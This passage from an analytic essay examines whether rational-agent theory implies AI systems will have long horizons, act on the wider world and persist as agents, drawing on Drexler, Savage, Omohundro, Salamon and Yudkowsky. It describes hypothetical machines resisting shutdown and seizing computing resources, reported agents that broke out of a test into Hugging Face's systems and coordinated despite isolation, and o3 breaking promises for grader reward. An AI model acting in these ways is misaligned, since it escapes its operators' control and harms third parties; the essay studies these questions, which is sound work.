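David Krueger, one of Leike's co-authors on reward modelling, suggested another route to long horizons. He treats an agent's effective horizon as part of what it values, and thinks people act as if theirs were shorter than it really is. If so, an agent with a longer horizon could offer them a trade that both sides like, in which they get whatever they want until the year 2200 and it gets everything after that.

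Suppose two agents each receive 1 unit per step forever, and the impatient one has a discount factor of 0.8 while the patient one has a factor of 0.99. An agent with a discount factor of γ values its income from step 20 onwards at γ²⁰/(1 − γ), which is about 0.06 for the impatient agent and about 82 for the patient one. The impatient agent will therefore accept a tenth of a unit today in exchange for all of its income from step 20, and the patient agent will receive both incomes from then on.

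This trade isn't a money pump, because the impatient agent got more than the future was worth to it, and neither agent violated an axiom or changed its mind. The argument therefore doesn't show anything about how far ahead a rational agent must look. It is a prediction about which agents will control most resources after many such trades, and it depends on several further assumptions.

At step 20 the impatient agent would rather keep its income, so the patient agent needs a court, or enough force, to make it honour the contract. The patient agent must also survive until then and still want what it bought. Lattimore and Hutter note that a constant discount factor can represent a constant chance of dying at each step. If both agents face a 5 per cent chance of destruction per step, the income from step 20 is worth about 5 to the patient agent and 0.02 to the impatient one. They would still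 trade, so ordinary risk weakens the effect without removing it. A high chance that courts, currencies or the agents' own goals won't last would weaken it much further.

Competition can also favour short-sighted agents. A patient agent has to give up something today for the sake of the future, and if agents must match their rivals' output at every step to stay in business, one that diverts resources to the year 2200 may fail first. Developers and customers mostly choose AI systems by how well they do their current tasks. Distant goals don't make a system more likely to be chosen unless they improve its work, and they make it less likely to be chosen if users notice them.

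Finally, selection can favor agents with long horizons only if someone builds or trains one. Otherwise, short-sighted agents have no one to sell their claims on future income to. Most short-sighted agents also have no such claims to sell. A translation program that cares only about the current text has no claim on income in the year 2200, so a patient agent would have to bargain with the people who do.

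## Whether a rational agent must act on the wider world

Agents differ in how much of the world they deal with, as well as in how far ahead they look. Drexler observed in 2019 that computer systems, unlike people, don't necessarily act in an open world. Someone who expects a rational machine to use or change everything within its reach is assuming that the machine acts in an open world.

"Open" can refer to what a system's actions can affect, what it knows about, or what its preferences concern. These three vary independently, as simple examples show.

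| System | What its actions can affect | What it knows about | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation program | The text it returns | History, chemistry, sport and much else | A good translation of the current text |
| Chess program | The next move | The rules and the position | Positions that lead to a win |
| Automatic flood gate | A whole valley | The height of the water | Water below a certain mark |
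| Household robot | Anything it can carry, spill or bump into | The house and the people in it | Depends on its training |

A flood gate that responds to a single number can still flood a valley. Conversely, an agent could care about how many trees are standing in the year 3000 but be able only to play chess.

Two household robots with the same arms and the same map of the house can both satisfy the axioms of expected utility while having very different goals. One wants a cup of tea on the desk by four o'clock. The other wants the house to stay tidy for as long as it stands, which gives it a reason to care about who visits and whether the owners sell.

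The translation program can affect much more than the text it returns, since two governments may sign a treaty after reading its work. But it doesn't choose its words for their effect on the treaty. Drexler mentions a chatbot, XiaoIce, whose developers trained it partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. XiaoIce also returns only text, but its training favoured text that kept the reader talking. We therefore can't tell from the form of a system's output how much of the world its preferences concern.

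### Functions without memory

Drexler claims that his translator can't violate the axioms, however much knowledge it contains. The same claim applies to other fixed functions, which map each input to an output and keep no state between calls.

The translator picks one of the possible English versions when given a German letter, and one of the possible versions of a recipe when given a French one. No option appears in both choices, so the choices can't conflict. If we enter the letter again, we get the same translation.

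The argument is less convincing for functions that choose between the same things repeatedly. Suppose a function takes the names of two fruits and returns the one to accept. It returns "apple" for apple and banana, "banana" for banana and cherry, and "cherry" for cherry and apple. The function has no memory, but a trader could still money-pump anyone who let it make their trades. Drexler could reply that each call is a separate agent that acts only once, or that the function merely gives advice and the preferences belong to the person who follows it. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on where we draw the boundary of the agent, not just on the function's lack of memory.

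We could repair the fruit function by making it rank apples above bananas above cherries. It would then be consistent, but it would still do nothing until somebody entered two names. Satisfying the axioms doesn't give it preferences about anything else, or anything else to act on.

A fixed function can also be part of a system that acts on the world. Drexler describes a car that drives to a destination chosen by its passenger and uses predictions of what people would disapprove of to help it steer. The predictor is only a fixed function from descriptions to predictions, but the car can hit someone. We therefore have to consider the scope of the whole system, not just its most intelligent part.

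### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

Drexler argues from the example of machine translation that broad knowledge can safely serve a bounded task. A good translator needs to know about people's motives, technical subjects and cultural references, so developers have a strong reason to give translation systems more knowledge. Google trained a single network on twelve pairs of languages. It had no more parameters than a network for one pair and translated nearly as well. The network encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, even when they came from different languages. It had apparently learned something about meaning in general, but it only translated text.

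This is good evidence that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, but it doesn't show that the two usually go together. Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation in this way. He also thinks similar knowledge could be extremely dangerous in an autonomous company that maximised profit without constraint.

Later developments have weakened one of his supporting arguments. He expected developers to reduce computing costs by removing abilities that a task didn't need, so an efficient translation system would be unable to plan a vehicle's route. But language models now translate, plan and write software with the same network, because a model with general training is easy to adapt to many tasks. A model that is translating a letter may also have the skills to break into a computer. A lack of ability no longer confines it to translating, though its training,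 its instructions or limits on what its output can do may.

### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists face a similar question about scope, because they must choose which acts, states and consequences to include before they can apply the theory. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, uses the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so these three acts give six consequences to rank, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs.

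If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, we need four states instead of two. If the cook would have to choose something else to eat after spoiling the omelette, we also have to divide the acts, into "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong" and "break it into the bowl, and go to a restaurant if that goes wrong".

We could continue like this until the cook was choosing a single policy for the rest of their life, in light of everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could come close to doing it. He thought we couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess this way. He therefore applied his theory to small worlds, which are problems we have artificially limited so that we can consider every possibility in advance. He couldn't state rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might depend on judgement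 and experience.

Savage also allowed consequences to involve anything a person might care about, including money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God. He suggested calling them states of the person, as opposed to states of the world. So neither his choice of a small world nor his account of consequences requires an agent to have preferences about the world at large.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many economists have forgotten Savage's restriction to small worlds. As he reads Savage, people start with gut feelings about what they would believe and choose in various situations, look for inconsistencies and revise their answers until none remain. They can finish only if they can consider every relevant situation beforehand. Binmore thinks a game is a small world almost by definition. *Are rational actor models rational outside small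 worlds* gives a small-world example from manufacturing, where a company can be sure that no other design for a can uses less tin. The designer of an aircraft's flight controls faces a large world, because the operating conditions are complex and uncertain.

### When a larger model changes the choice

A choice that is best in a small model may not be best in a larger one. Suppose someone on the way to a village fair can take one of two free bets. The first pays £12 if it rains, and the second pays £10 if it stays dry. They think rain and dry weather are equally likely, and they value each pound equally. The first bet is worth £6 on average and the second is worth £5, so they take the first.

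Suppose the fair opens only in dry weather, and a pound they can't spend there is worth half as much to them. The first bet is then worth 0.5 × 12 × 0.5 = 3 and the second is still worth 5, so they should take the second. The small model gave the wrong answer because money isn't equally valuable to them in all weather.

According to the abstract of *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992), Savage's axioms show that maximising expected utility is rational when we model all the uncertainties explicitly, but they don't by themselves make it optimal in a small world.

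*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) says that Savage worried briefly about whether adding detail could change the best act. He assumed an ideal in which the small model already reflects everything it leaves out, so added detail can't change the choice. The paper instead accepts that such changes happen, and says that people should enlarge their models as they deliberate. They might then commit to one act and later find that they should have chosen another. A set of bets that combined both acts could guarantee a loss, but nobody would take the second after committing to the first.

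This gives an agent a reason to learn about the wider world, because a larger model can help it choose better by its own standards. But after learning when the fair opens, the person going there still has the same goal, which is to enjoy the afternoon. They also don't need to model everything. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which an agent whose awareness is growing can rely on its current model for a particular decision.

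### Possibilities the agent hasn't thought of

An agent can add the fair's opening hours to its model because it can think of them. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) uses a coin toss to illustrate the harder case of events the agent hasn't thought of. We know to ask a clairvoyant whether the coin will land heads. To learn about events we haven't thought of, we would have to ask a psychic whether something strange will happen, and the psychic might answer that our opponent will have a heart attack while the coin is in the air.

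Economists call this kind of ignorance unawareness. The agent has no thoughts about an event at all, which is different from giving it a low probability. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) gives the example of an agreement to buy shares, where the opportunities and liabilities a buyer perceives may depend on whether they have read the fine print.

One way to model unawareness is to use several sets of possible states, from less to more detailed. An agent with a less detailed set has no conception of some events that a more detailed set includes. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a version of expected utility in which preferences depend on the agent's level of awareness, so learning about a new possibility can change them. A simpler approach is to add one more state for everything else. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012)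 recounts Machina's suggestion to call this state "none of the above" and his warning that its consequence would be very poorly defined.

The economist Peter Hammond thinks most of this work still assumes too much, because it relies on a complete list of possibilities that the theorist can see even if the agent can't. *Bayesian Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2024) does without such a list. A decision tree is a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes. An enlivened tree can gain branches that the agent left out of its model because it couldn't foresee them or couldn't handle so many.

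One of his examples is a chess game from 2006, in which the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to the program Deep Fritz by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Kramnik played the losing queen move on move 34. He said afterwards that he had been calculating that line since move 29 and had rechecked it many times. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become so attached to his plan that his model left no room for the checkmate. (Kramnik said he couldn't explain it.)

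Even a careful player can rarely follow every line to the end of the game. The player has to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position is, on a scale where a win is 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If something outside the model may turn up, the value of a move becomes

(1 − η)v + ηw,

where η is the probability of a surprise, v is the value of the position without one, and w is the player's estimate of its value with one.

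Suppose a move leads to a position with v = 0.5, but the player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a surprise and sets w at −0.5. The move is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. A quieter move worth 0.45, with no apparent room for surprises, is better, although a player who ignored surprises would have rejected it. The player doesn't need to know what the surprise might be. Some chess programs estimate a position's value in a similar way, by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results.

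Hammond proves that an agent maximises a form of subjective expected utility in these trees if its preferences satisfy a continuity condition and a consistency condition across decision trees. Where the agent can't follow a branch any further, a number like w, which Hammond calls a subjective evaluation, replaces a described consequence. The theorem doesn't require these numbers to be accurate or well founded, though Hammond accepts that a fuller account of rationality would.

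So an agent can satisfy Hammond's conditions whether it seeks out the unknown or avoids it. A household robot that finds an unfamiliar door will open it only if it sets w high enough.

The conditions also don't determine how the agent will rank outcomes it has just discovered. In Hammond's framework, the agent's new utility function agrees with the old one about the old outcomes, but it can assign any values to new ones. If the robot opens the door and finds a garden, it might care about the state of the lawn or be indifferent to everything in the garden.

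### A chess machine that knows it has a computer

An agent that is indifferent to the wider world may still act on it. Omohundro opened his 2008 paper on AI drives with the example of a chess-playing robot. He warned that without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, break into other computers and acquire resources. It can't win a game if somebody turns it off, and it could play better with more computing power.

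Suppose such a machine has a 90 per cent chance of winning its current game. It could raise this to 92 per cent by shutting down the other programs on its computer. If a win has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0, shutting them down has an expected utility of 0.92, against 0.9 for leaving them running. The machine therefore shuts them down, even if one of them controls the heating in a hospital, because nothing outside the game affects its utility.

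Critics of Omohundro's argument point out that chess programs have existed for decades and now play far better than any person, finding plans that people can't. Yet we haven't seen them try to shut down other programs to get more computing power. The argument predicts that chess machines would do this, so it seems to have failed its most direct test.

But ordinary chess programs lack two things that Omohundro's machine needs: a model of the computer they run on, and options other than legal chess moves. They therefore never consider shutting down other programs. Their success shows that a system can become extremely good at a difficult task without knowing about the wider world, but it isn't evidence of what a system with a narrow goal, broad knowledge and many ways to act would do.

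It is less clear whether we can keep more general systems within a small world. Krueger thinks it seems easy to make agents that are ignorant of, or indifferent to, everything outside the domain their makers give them, but he isn't satisfied with our understanding of how to do it. Chess is unusually easy because programmers can write down its whole imaginary universe. They can't do the same for a machine meant to make as many diamonds as possible, because it needs a model of the physical world. Kosoy suspects that even a superhuman AI mathematician would have to build its own models of how mathematical objects behave, which suggests that general reasoning might be hard to avoid. But this ability alone wouldn't give the mathematician a model of its own computer or a way to act on it.

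A program can also affect the world outside its task without representing that world. Suppose a chess program learns from its own games and has no limit on its memory use. When the computer runs out of memory, the operating system may free some by closing other programs. The chess program can then examine more positions and win more often, so training might favour a way of searching that fills the memory early, even if the chess program has no representation of the other programs. This case is hypothetical and depends on how the search and training work, and a simple cap on memory would prevent it. But in a similar case, an evolutionary algorithm for noughts and crosses reportedly learned to make the board so large that rival programs crashed.

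### Wide goals and wide means

The only goal of Omohundro's machine is to win at chess, but it uses the wider world as a means to that goal. Another machine's goal might be to control as many computers as possible for its own sake. Both would break into a computer, so a break-in alone wouldn't show which goal a machine had. We could find out by giving each machine as much computing power as chess requires. The other machine would still break into more computers, but the chess machine would no longer have a reason to do so to improve its play, though it might still guard the ones it had.

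The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face illustrate this distinction. If METR was right about their motive, their goal was about the test, but they pursued it through another company's systems.

Drexler argues that a system with a task of limited scope and duration would only waste resources by pursuing longer-term aims such as acquiring more power. Such limits do make acquiring power less useful, and Drexler is right about many tasks, but not all. A translation system would waste time if it spent an hour taking over a second computer to save one second. But a machine with a month to prove a difficult theorem might benefit enough from the second computer to justify the hour.

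Developers can limit what the system can do, or they can penalize actions that affect the wider world. Drexler suggests penalizing the use of resources and unintended effects on people. If the chess machine loses 0.05 of utility for interfering with another program, it will leave the others running, because it would gain only 0.02 by shutting them down. Its preferences then concern more of the world, and the system is safer as a result.

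But developers can be unaware of possibilities too. They can penalize shutting down programs only if they have thought of it, and a capable machine may find a method that isn't on their list. They could penalize every unlisted method, but that would also discourage the machine from finding harmless new ones, which may be what they built it to do.

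## Human features in the picture of the rational agent

Omohundro's chess machine is a single agent that keeps one goal from move to move and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. People are a lot like this, and Drexler traces the resemblance to the origin of rational-agent models, which began as idealised models of human decision makers. Theorists left out the content of human minds, such as people's particular values and limited memories, but kept the mind's role, which is to guide one individual's choices. Drexler thinks writers on AI then assumed that any highly intelligent machine would fill the same role.

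A model's origin doesn't make it wrong. People presumably learned to count with things like sheep, but arithmetic works just as well for stars. To find out whether the rational-agent model carries over human features, we have to check each one against the axioms.

### Five assumptions about advanced AI

Drexler lists five common assumptions about advanced AI. All five are true of animals, but he argues that none has to be true of a machine.

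| Assumption | Do the axioms require it? | Does the usual argument about AI assume it? | An AI system without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists as an individual | They require one set of preferences, whatever has them | Yes | Separate models that plan, criticise and act |
| It learns from its own experience | No | Often | A car that learns from recordings made by thousands of others |
| It develops by changing itself | No | Yes, in Omohundro's version | A model that its developers retrain or replace |
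| It exists continuously | No | Yes | A translator that runs only when a text arrives |
| It pursues goals in the world | No | Yes | A program that proves a theorem on request and stops |

When a self-driving car skids on ice, its makers can use the recording to update every car they have sold, including cars that have never been near ice. The axioms apply equally to preferences an agent learned from its own mistakes and preferences it received in a software update.

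Animals can't avoid changing themselves, because they grow, heal and learn. But a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can stay the same for months while its developers train a replacement. Omohundro predicted that machines that improve themselves would come to represent their goals as utility functions. Developers could make the same change to a system that can't improve itself, but for their own reasons.

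The robot that only twitches shows that the axioms don't require goals in the world. It is less clear whether they require unity and persistence. The axioms apply to preferences that belong to a single agent, and a money pump works only if that agent persists long enough to lose something.

### When several agents make up a system

A group of rational agents may not behave like one rational agent, as with the company board, whose majority preferences can form a cycle even if no member's do. Drexler thinks people too readily assume that a collection of advanced AI agents will act as a single one. He notes that there is no standard way to combine the agents' utilities, and that agents who each do the best they can may leave everyone worse off.

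Suppose two trading programs each earn 5 a day. Either can pay 1 for a faster connection, which takes 2 from the other program if that program hasn't bought one too. Buying earns a program 6 instead of 5 if the other doesn't buy, and 4 instead of 3 if it does. Both therefore buy and earn 4, though they would each have earned 5 if neither had bought.

Drexler's conclusion that a system of rational agents need not maximise any utility function is too strong if taken literally. If both programs are deterministic, so is the pair, and Shah's construction gives a utility function over histories that fits whatever the pair does. But no utility function fits the pair's behaviour if we count only the programs' earnings as outcomes and require that outcomes where both earn more are better. People usually have this kind of function in mind when they imagine a group of machines working towards a common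 end.

A user may want agents that don't share a goal. For example, one model could propose a plan and another could look for its flaws, and the user could question either without the other. This isn't possible with a single agent, so Drexler regards a group of agents as structurally different from a single agent, however we describe the group's joint behaviour.

He also wrote that developers can cleanly avoid collusion between agents, for instance by using fixed functions, which can't negotiate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't fixed functions, and they coordinated even though they were meant to be isolated. Yet about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, so they hadn't become a single agent.

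### An economy that violates Independence

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asks in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* whether expected-utility maximisers are only one of the things that minds can grow into. She defines a VNM agent, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern, as an entity that has a fixed utility function and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, unless something interferes with its hardware. This definition is stricter than the axioms, which don't require an agent to keep the same utility function.

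Perhaps almost any mind would become a VNM agent once it was intelligent enough. Or perhaps people happened to discover some simple mathematics for such agents, took them as role models, and passed the habit on to language models. Salamon guesses that there are several simple patterns for a mind, each of which can sustain itself for a time. People get better at whichever pattern they believe in, whether that is maximising expected utility or another.

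She offers an economy as a possible example of another pattern, an idea she took from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Suppose a town auctions a plot of land. A farmer with 60 coins wants it for a field, and a merchant with 50 wants it for a market. The farmer wins, so the town gets a field. Now suppose there is some chance of a flood that would make the plot useless. The farmer worries about floods and spends 20 coins on sandbags before the auction, leaving 40. If no flood comes, the merchant wins and the town gets a market.

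Adding the same chance of a flood to both options changed the town's choice between them, which violates Independence. The farmer and the merchant may each satisfy all four axioms. The town's choice changed because the amount of influence each of them had over it changed.

Yet economies become more productive over time as they build machines, accumulate knowledge and reward people who find cheaper methods. If Salamon is right to treat an economy as something like an agent, a system can become very powerful without coming to obey the axioms. She is cautious about the example because she doesn't know what mathematics would explain how an economy protects itself from invaders, thieves or people who would corrupt its central bank. But she also doesn't know how a VNM agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

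Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple who want to be fair to each other. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob would rather live in Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, and if he does, they will move there. Suppose California has a utility of 2 for Alice and 10 for Bob, and that the couple choose the plan with the highest product of their expected utilities.

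| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if Bob gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |
| California if Bob gets the job, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

With no chance of California, they choose Boston. With the chance, they choose Atlanta as their second choice, because Bob already does well out of the plan. This violates Independence. (Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the couple don't have to compare their utilities directly. They do have to agree on a zero point for each.)

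A trader might try to exploit them by waiting until Bob fails to get the job, then offering to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they recalculated the products without California, they would accept. But they can refuse and keep to the original plan, which was fair because it gave Bob a good chance of something he wanted very much. Their refusal depends on an opportunity they no longer have, so it violates Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that Gustafsson's money pumps rely on. Thornley's rule for agents with incomplete preferences also violates this principle and, like the refusal, protects the agent from losing money.

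We could say instead that the couple care about fairness, and that "Atlanta after Bob had his chance" is a different outcome from "Atlanta". They would then satisfy Independence, like Machina's mother with her coin. Salamon finds it more natural to say that the couple violate the axiom. Either way, we can't use a fixed ranking of the three cities to predict where they will move.

One commenter expects a single elegant theory to replace expected utility, because conceptual progress usually works that way. Salamon answers that biology often has several stable solutions to one problem, as when animals find their way by sight, sonar or smell. An economy and a fair-minded couple are interesting candidates for such solutions, but nobody has shown that an artificial mind modeled on either would stay that way as it became more capable.

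### Whether rationality needs a lasting agent

Salamon suspects that using the theorem to predict real minds requires assumptions that are often false:

- An agent gains nothing by running its mind in one way rather than another, and keeps control of its mind for free. But a ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and a company that hires creative scientists has to pay extra to keep their work strictly in line with its goals.
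- The agent's preferences satisfy Independence.
- The agent cares only about the external world, and not about how it makes its decisions.
- The agent can reliably aim its choices at the things it cares about. It is hard, for example, to build a mind that pursues actual diamonds.

In reply, the commenter Habryka says that Independence is the only one of these that the axioms rely on. This is right about the theorem, which needs only a set of preferences at one moment. But Salamon finds it hard to say what those preferences would be without a mind that lasts, has beliefs, and chooses its actions based on its beliefs and preferences.

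Another commenter argues, conversely, that if there is no persisting agent, the word "rational" has nothing to describe, and it makes no sense to complain that the system violates the axioms. That would be like changing the subject from physical objects to mathematical structures and then saying that something is no longer wet.

Restricting the axioms to lasting agents protects them from counterexamples, but it also limits what we can predict from them. The claim that capable systems will obey the axioms then covers only those that are already lasting agents, and somebody has to show that a given machine is one.

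Suppose a company starts a new copy of a model for every trade and deletes the copy afterwards. Each copy has the circular preferences over fruit from the first money pump, so after three trades the company has its original apple and three cents less. No copy has lost anything, because each made one trade and got the fruit it preferred. The company has a good reason to retrain the model to have consistent preferences, and can choose which preference to reverse based on what it wants the fruit for. But the exploitation gives the copies no reason to care about anything after their own trade.

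It isn't obvious what the lasting agent would be in a language model's case. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for five different things (the weights, a single running instance, the family of related models and their successors, a goal, or a preference) to see whether this changes their behaviour. When a user closes a conversation, the instance may end while the weights remain. Retraining changes the weights, but the family continues. A model that tried to preserve itself would therefore act differently depending on what it took itself to be. People seldom have this problem, because a person has one body.

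Decision theorists usually start with an individual agent and ask what it should choose. *Theories of Values and Theories of Agents* notes that if we start from physical processes instead, we have to explain why there are individuals at all, which is a central part of explaining how life began. For animals, much of the explanation is natural selection.

### What selection favours

Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that that explanation doesn't carry over to machines. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal passes on its genes only if it lives long enough to reproduce, as all its ancestors did, so every mental ability of animals evolved in the service of survival and reproduction.

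AI developers choose parameters, network designs, training methods and data, and they judge them by how well the resulting system does its tasks, not by whether the system survives. Even a poor intermediate version of a network contributes to the final one, because the next update starts from it, whereas an organism that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation. Good designs also spread between laboratories through publications and shared code, whereas bats can't inherit wings from birds.

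Drexler concludes that training normally produces responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. Training a system to win a game doesn't give it a reason to play often, or to play at all. He expects longer tasks to require lasting knowledge and skills, but not a lasting self. A fleet of machines that pool their data, for instance, accumulates knowledge even if individual machines are scrapped.

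The original title overstates the essay's argument. Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he writes that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that they may acquire persistent goals through reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing or deliberate design. He calls this contingent agency because it depends on how people build and train a system. He denies only that intelligence comes with animal-like drives by default.

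Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals. Breeders selected dairy cattle for milk, and the cattle now produce far more than their wild ancestors did but depend on people for care. He therefore worries mainly about systems that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds have done by maximising engagement.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people confuse two meanings of the word "goal". In his view, an animal's goals are a bundle of drives that are tied to self-preservation and present in every situation, while a machine's goals are narrow targets that depend on the situation. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that intelligent aliens might well be selfish and hungry for power, but only because they too would probably be products of natural selection.

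Boudry applies the distinction to deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else does not know that it is deceiving anything, but the deception serves an interest because the moth's genes become more common if it works. A deployed language model has no such stake in whether its false statements succeed, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive.

This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't tell us much about the danger. A mule can't pass on its genes, but it still runs from a fire because its parents' species evolved to do so. The habits that evolution gave the animal are what matter. Training also creates habits, and it makes false statements more common if they earn reward. The late version of o3 broke its promises more often when it had learned that a grader rewarded finishing the task, whether or not we call that a real interest.

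Boudry also discusses an exchange about whether AI systems have drives. Séb Krier of Google criticised the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI, for assuming that AI capabilities must come in a single entity with its own drives. The project answered that people in the laboratories talk about AI motivations because doing so helps with prediction. This is close to Fernandez's proposal that a system is goal-directed if treating it as goal-directed is the most efficient way to predict it. On this view, we can test whether each system has drives, and the fact that a system never had to struggle for survival doesn't show whether it has them.

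### Reasons to expect such agents anyway

Omohundro meant his argument to apply to any sufficiently powerful system, whatever its design. It doesn't mention bodies, ancestors or fear of death. A machine with a lasting goal has the same reason to resist being switched off whether it evolved or was built in a laboratory. The human origin of the rational-agent model therefore doesn't refute his argument.

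Drexler accepts the reasoning but points out that it applies only if the system acts on a final goal instead of merely reasoning about one. He thinks the burden of proof is on his opponents, because they claim that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous agent, while he needs only one way of building capable AI that avoids this. He is right if the claim is about what intelligence implies, but his argument is less helpful for predicting what will happen, since one safe design doesn't stop anyone from building a different one.

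Another argument is that development will tend towards human-like agency from many starting points. Drexler finds it persuasive that rational, mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a condition that nearby systems tend to move towards, but he disagrees about how many systems are near enough. A commenter on Salamon's essay suggests a mechanism. An agent that cares about future results has a reason to protect and improve its ability to pursue them, so if it can modify itself, it may become more and more like a VNM agent. This process doesn't depend on the axioms, but it requires an agent that already cares about the future, so it would never start in a program that translates one text at a time.

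Byrnes adds that, other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will have more effect on it than one that also cares about other things. Salamon doubts that such agents would therefore replace all others, because they might do best by filling the world with agents unlike themselves. For example, a mind that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might create researchers with a general love of mathematics, because supervising them closely would take a lot of resources.

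The simplest reason to expect persistent agents is that people want them. *Position* (2025), which warns against treating language-model agents as normal agents, reports that leading laboratories and technology companies are increasingly focused on building these agents, and that some people expect them to become the usual interface between humans and machines. One reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI systems were recently just chatbots and now pursue goals over short periods. The reader expects agents with a fairly coherent identity and long-term goals soon, and suggests that if Boudry thinks they would be uniquely dangerous, he should say that nobody should build them. Boudry does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because he accepts that millions of rounds of selection in the wild could produce machines with drives of their own.

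Drexler's distinction between lasting knowledge and a lasting self may not help much here. Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a warehouse for a year, starting a new instance every morning with the previous day's notes and deleting it at night. If the notes include the goal and a list of obstacles, each instance will carry on where the last one stopped, and the whole arrangement will pursue one goal for a year. To find out whether the arrangement would resist the company's attempts to change that goal, we would have to examine the notes and the instances together.

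### How the 2019 expectations have fared

Current systems match much of what Drexler wrote about how AI differs from organisms. Developers train models on pooled data, run many copies on demand and replace old versions with new ones. Many applications combine several models with search tools and ordinary software. AI systems also help design and test other AI systems, which is closer to the automated research he described than to a single machine rewriting itself.

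His expectation that systems would lack abilities far from their task has proved much less accurate, as we saw with language models that do more than translate. Information missing from a system's training and inputs still limits what it can do, as he said, but developers now train their leading models on such varied material that this limit rules out much less than he expected.

Drexler's record on agents is mixed. Companies are investing heavily in agents, although he argued that large, unified agents would offer no compelling advantage over a collection of services. But he never claimed people wouldn't build agents, and he counted them among the products that could provide services. A programming agent that works for several hours, hands over its code and stops fits his account well.

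The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit it less well, because they went far outside a bounded task. Drexler had said that optimisation would tend to reduce such risks when a task is limited in space, time and scope and the system is penalised for using resources or causing side effects. The test was nominally limited, but any penalties the agents faced for leaving it were too small to keep them inside.

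## Where lasting goals could come from instead

If the axioms don't give an agent goals for the future, its training still might. Yudkowsky argued this in 2026, in a comment under Shah's essay, now titled *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. In almost any training environment where the grade depends on what happens later, an agent that keeps trading apples for cherries, cherries for bananas and bananas for apples gets a worse grade than one that doesn't, so training makes this circular trading less common. Animals that waste energy running in circles also do worse, which Yudkowsky thinks is why they mostly behave as if they ranked the things they want.

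Given Shah's proof, we can say that the trading agent simply prefers histories full of circular trades. Yudkowsky answers that such a preference wouldn't survive training. For example, a courier robot might have ten minutes to work, need two minutes per delivery and get one point per parcel. If it spends six minutes driving round the block, it delivers two parcels, and if it drives straight to each house, it delivers five. The axioms allow a preference for driving round the block, but the reward in the REINFORCE update is 5 for the direct routes and 2 for the detour, so training strengthens the direct routes more.

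One reply split the argument into two claims:

- The agent cares about future states, for some reason that we still have to supply.
- If a highly competent agent cares about future states, it will seek resources, protect itself and do the other things that people fear.

The commenter accepts the claim about competent agents, and takes Shah's point to be only that the claim isn't enough without a reason to expect agents to have preferences about future states. An agent might want to avoid all planning and act at random from moment to moment. No matter how competent it was at this, it could still gather no resources.

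Training may give AI systems lasting goals. The commenter agrees that developers already train models on results, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on code. The commenter also expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about future states by default. But no theorem guarantees this, which the commenter thinks could matter a great deal for making AI safe.

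The discussion then turned to whether "coherence arguments" should include arguments about training. Whatever we call these arguments, it helps to keep them separate from the theorems. The claim that developers will grade models on distant results is a forecast about companies, and it could be false without affecting any theorem.

### What grading can remove

Some evidence suggests that training on results makes models more consistent. Chandak and colleagues (2025), cited in Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast events. Although the training didn't directly target consistency, the models' forecasts became less open to arbitrage, meaning a set of bets that exploits inconsistent probabilities to profit whatever happens. This is the kind of effect Yudkowsky describes, but it concerns what the models believe, not what they want.

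Grading removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the grade. If the courier robot likes to leave the depot by the left-hand door, and both doors are equally close to the road, the preference doesn't affect the grade, so training need not remove it. The grade can also depend on the route. Developers might subtract a point whenever the robot drives across a lawn, even if the grass later recovers. The robot may then learn to care about how it delivers parcels as well as whether they arrive.

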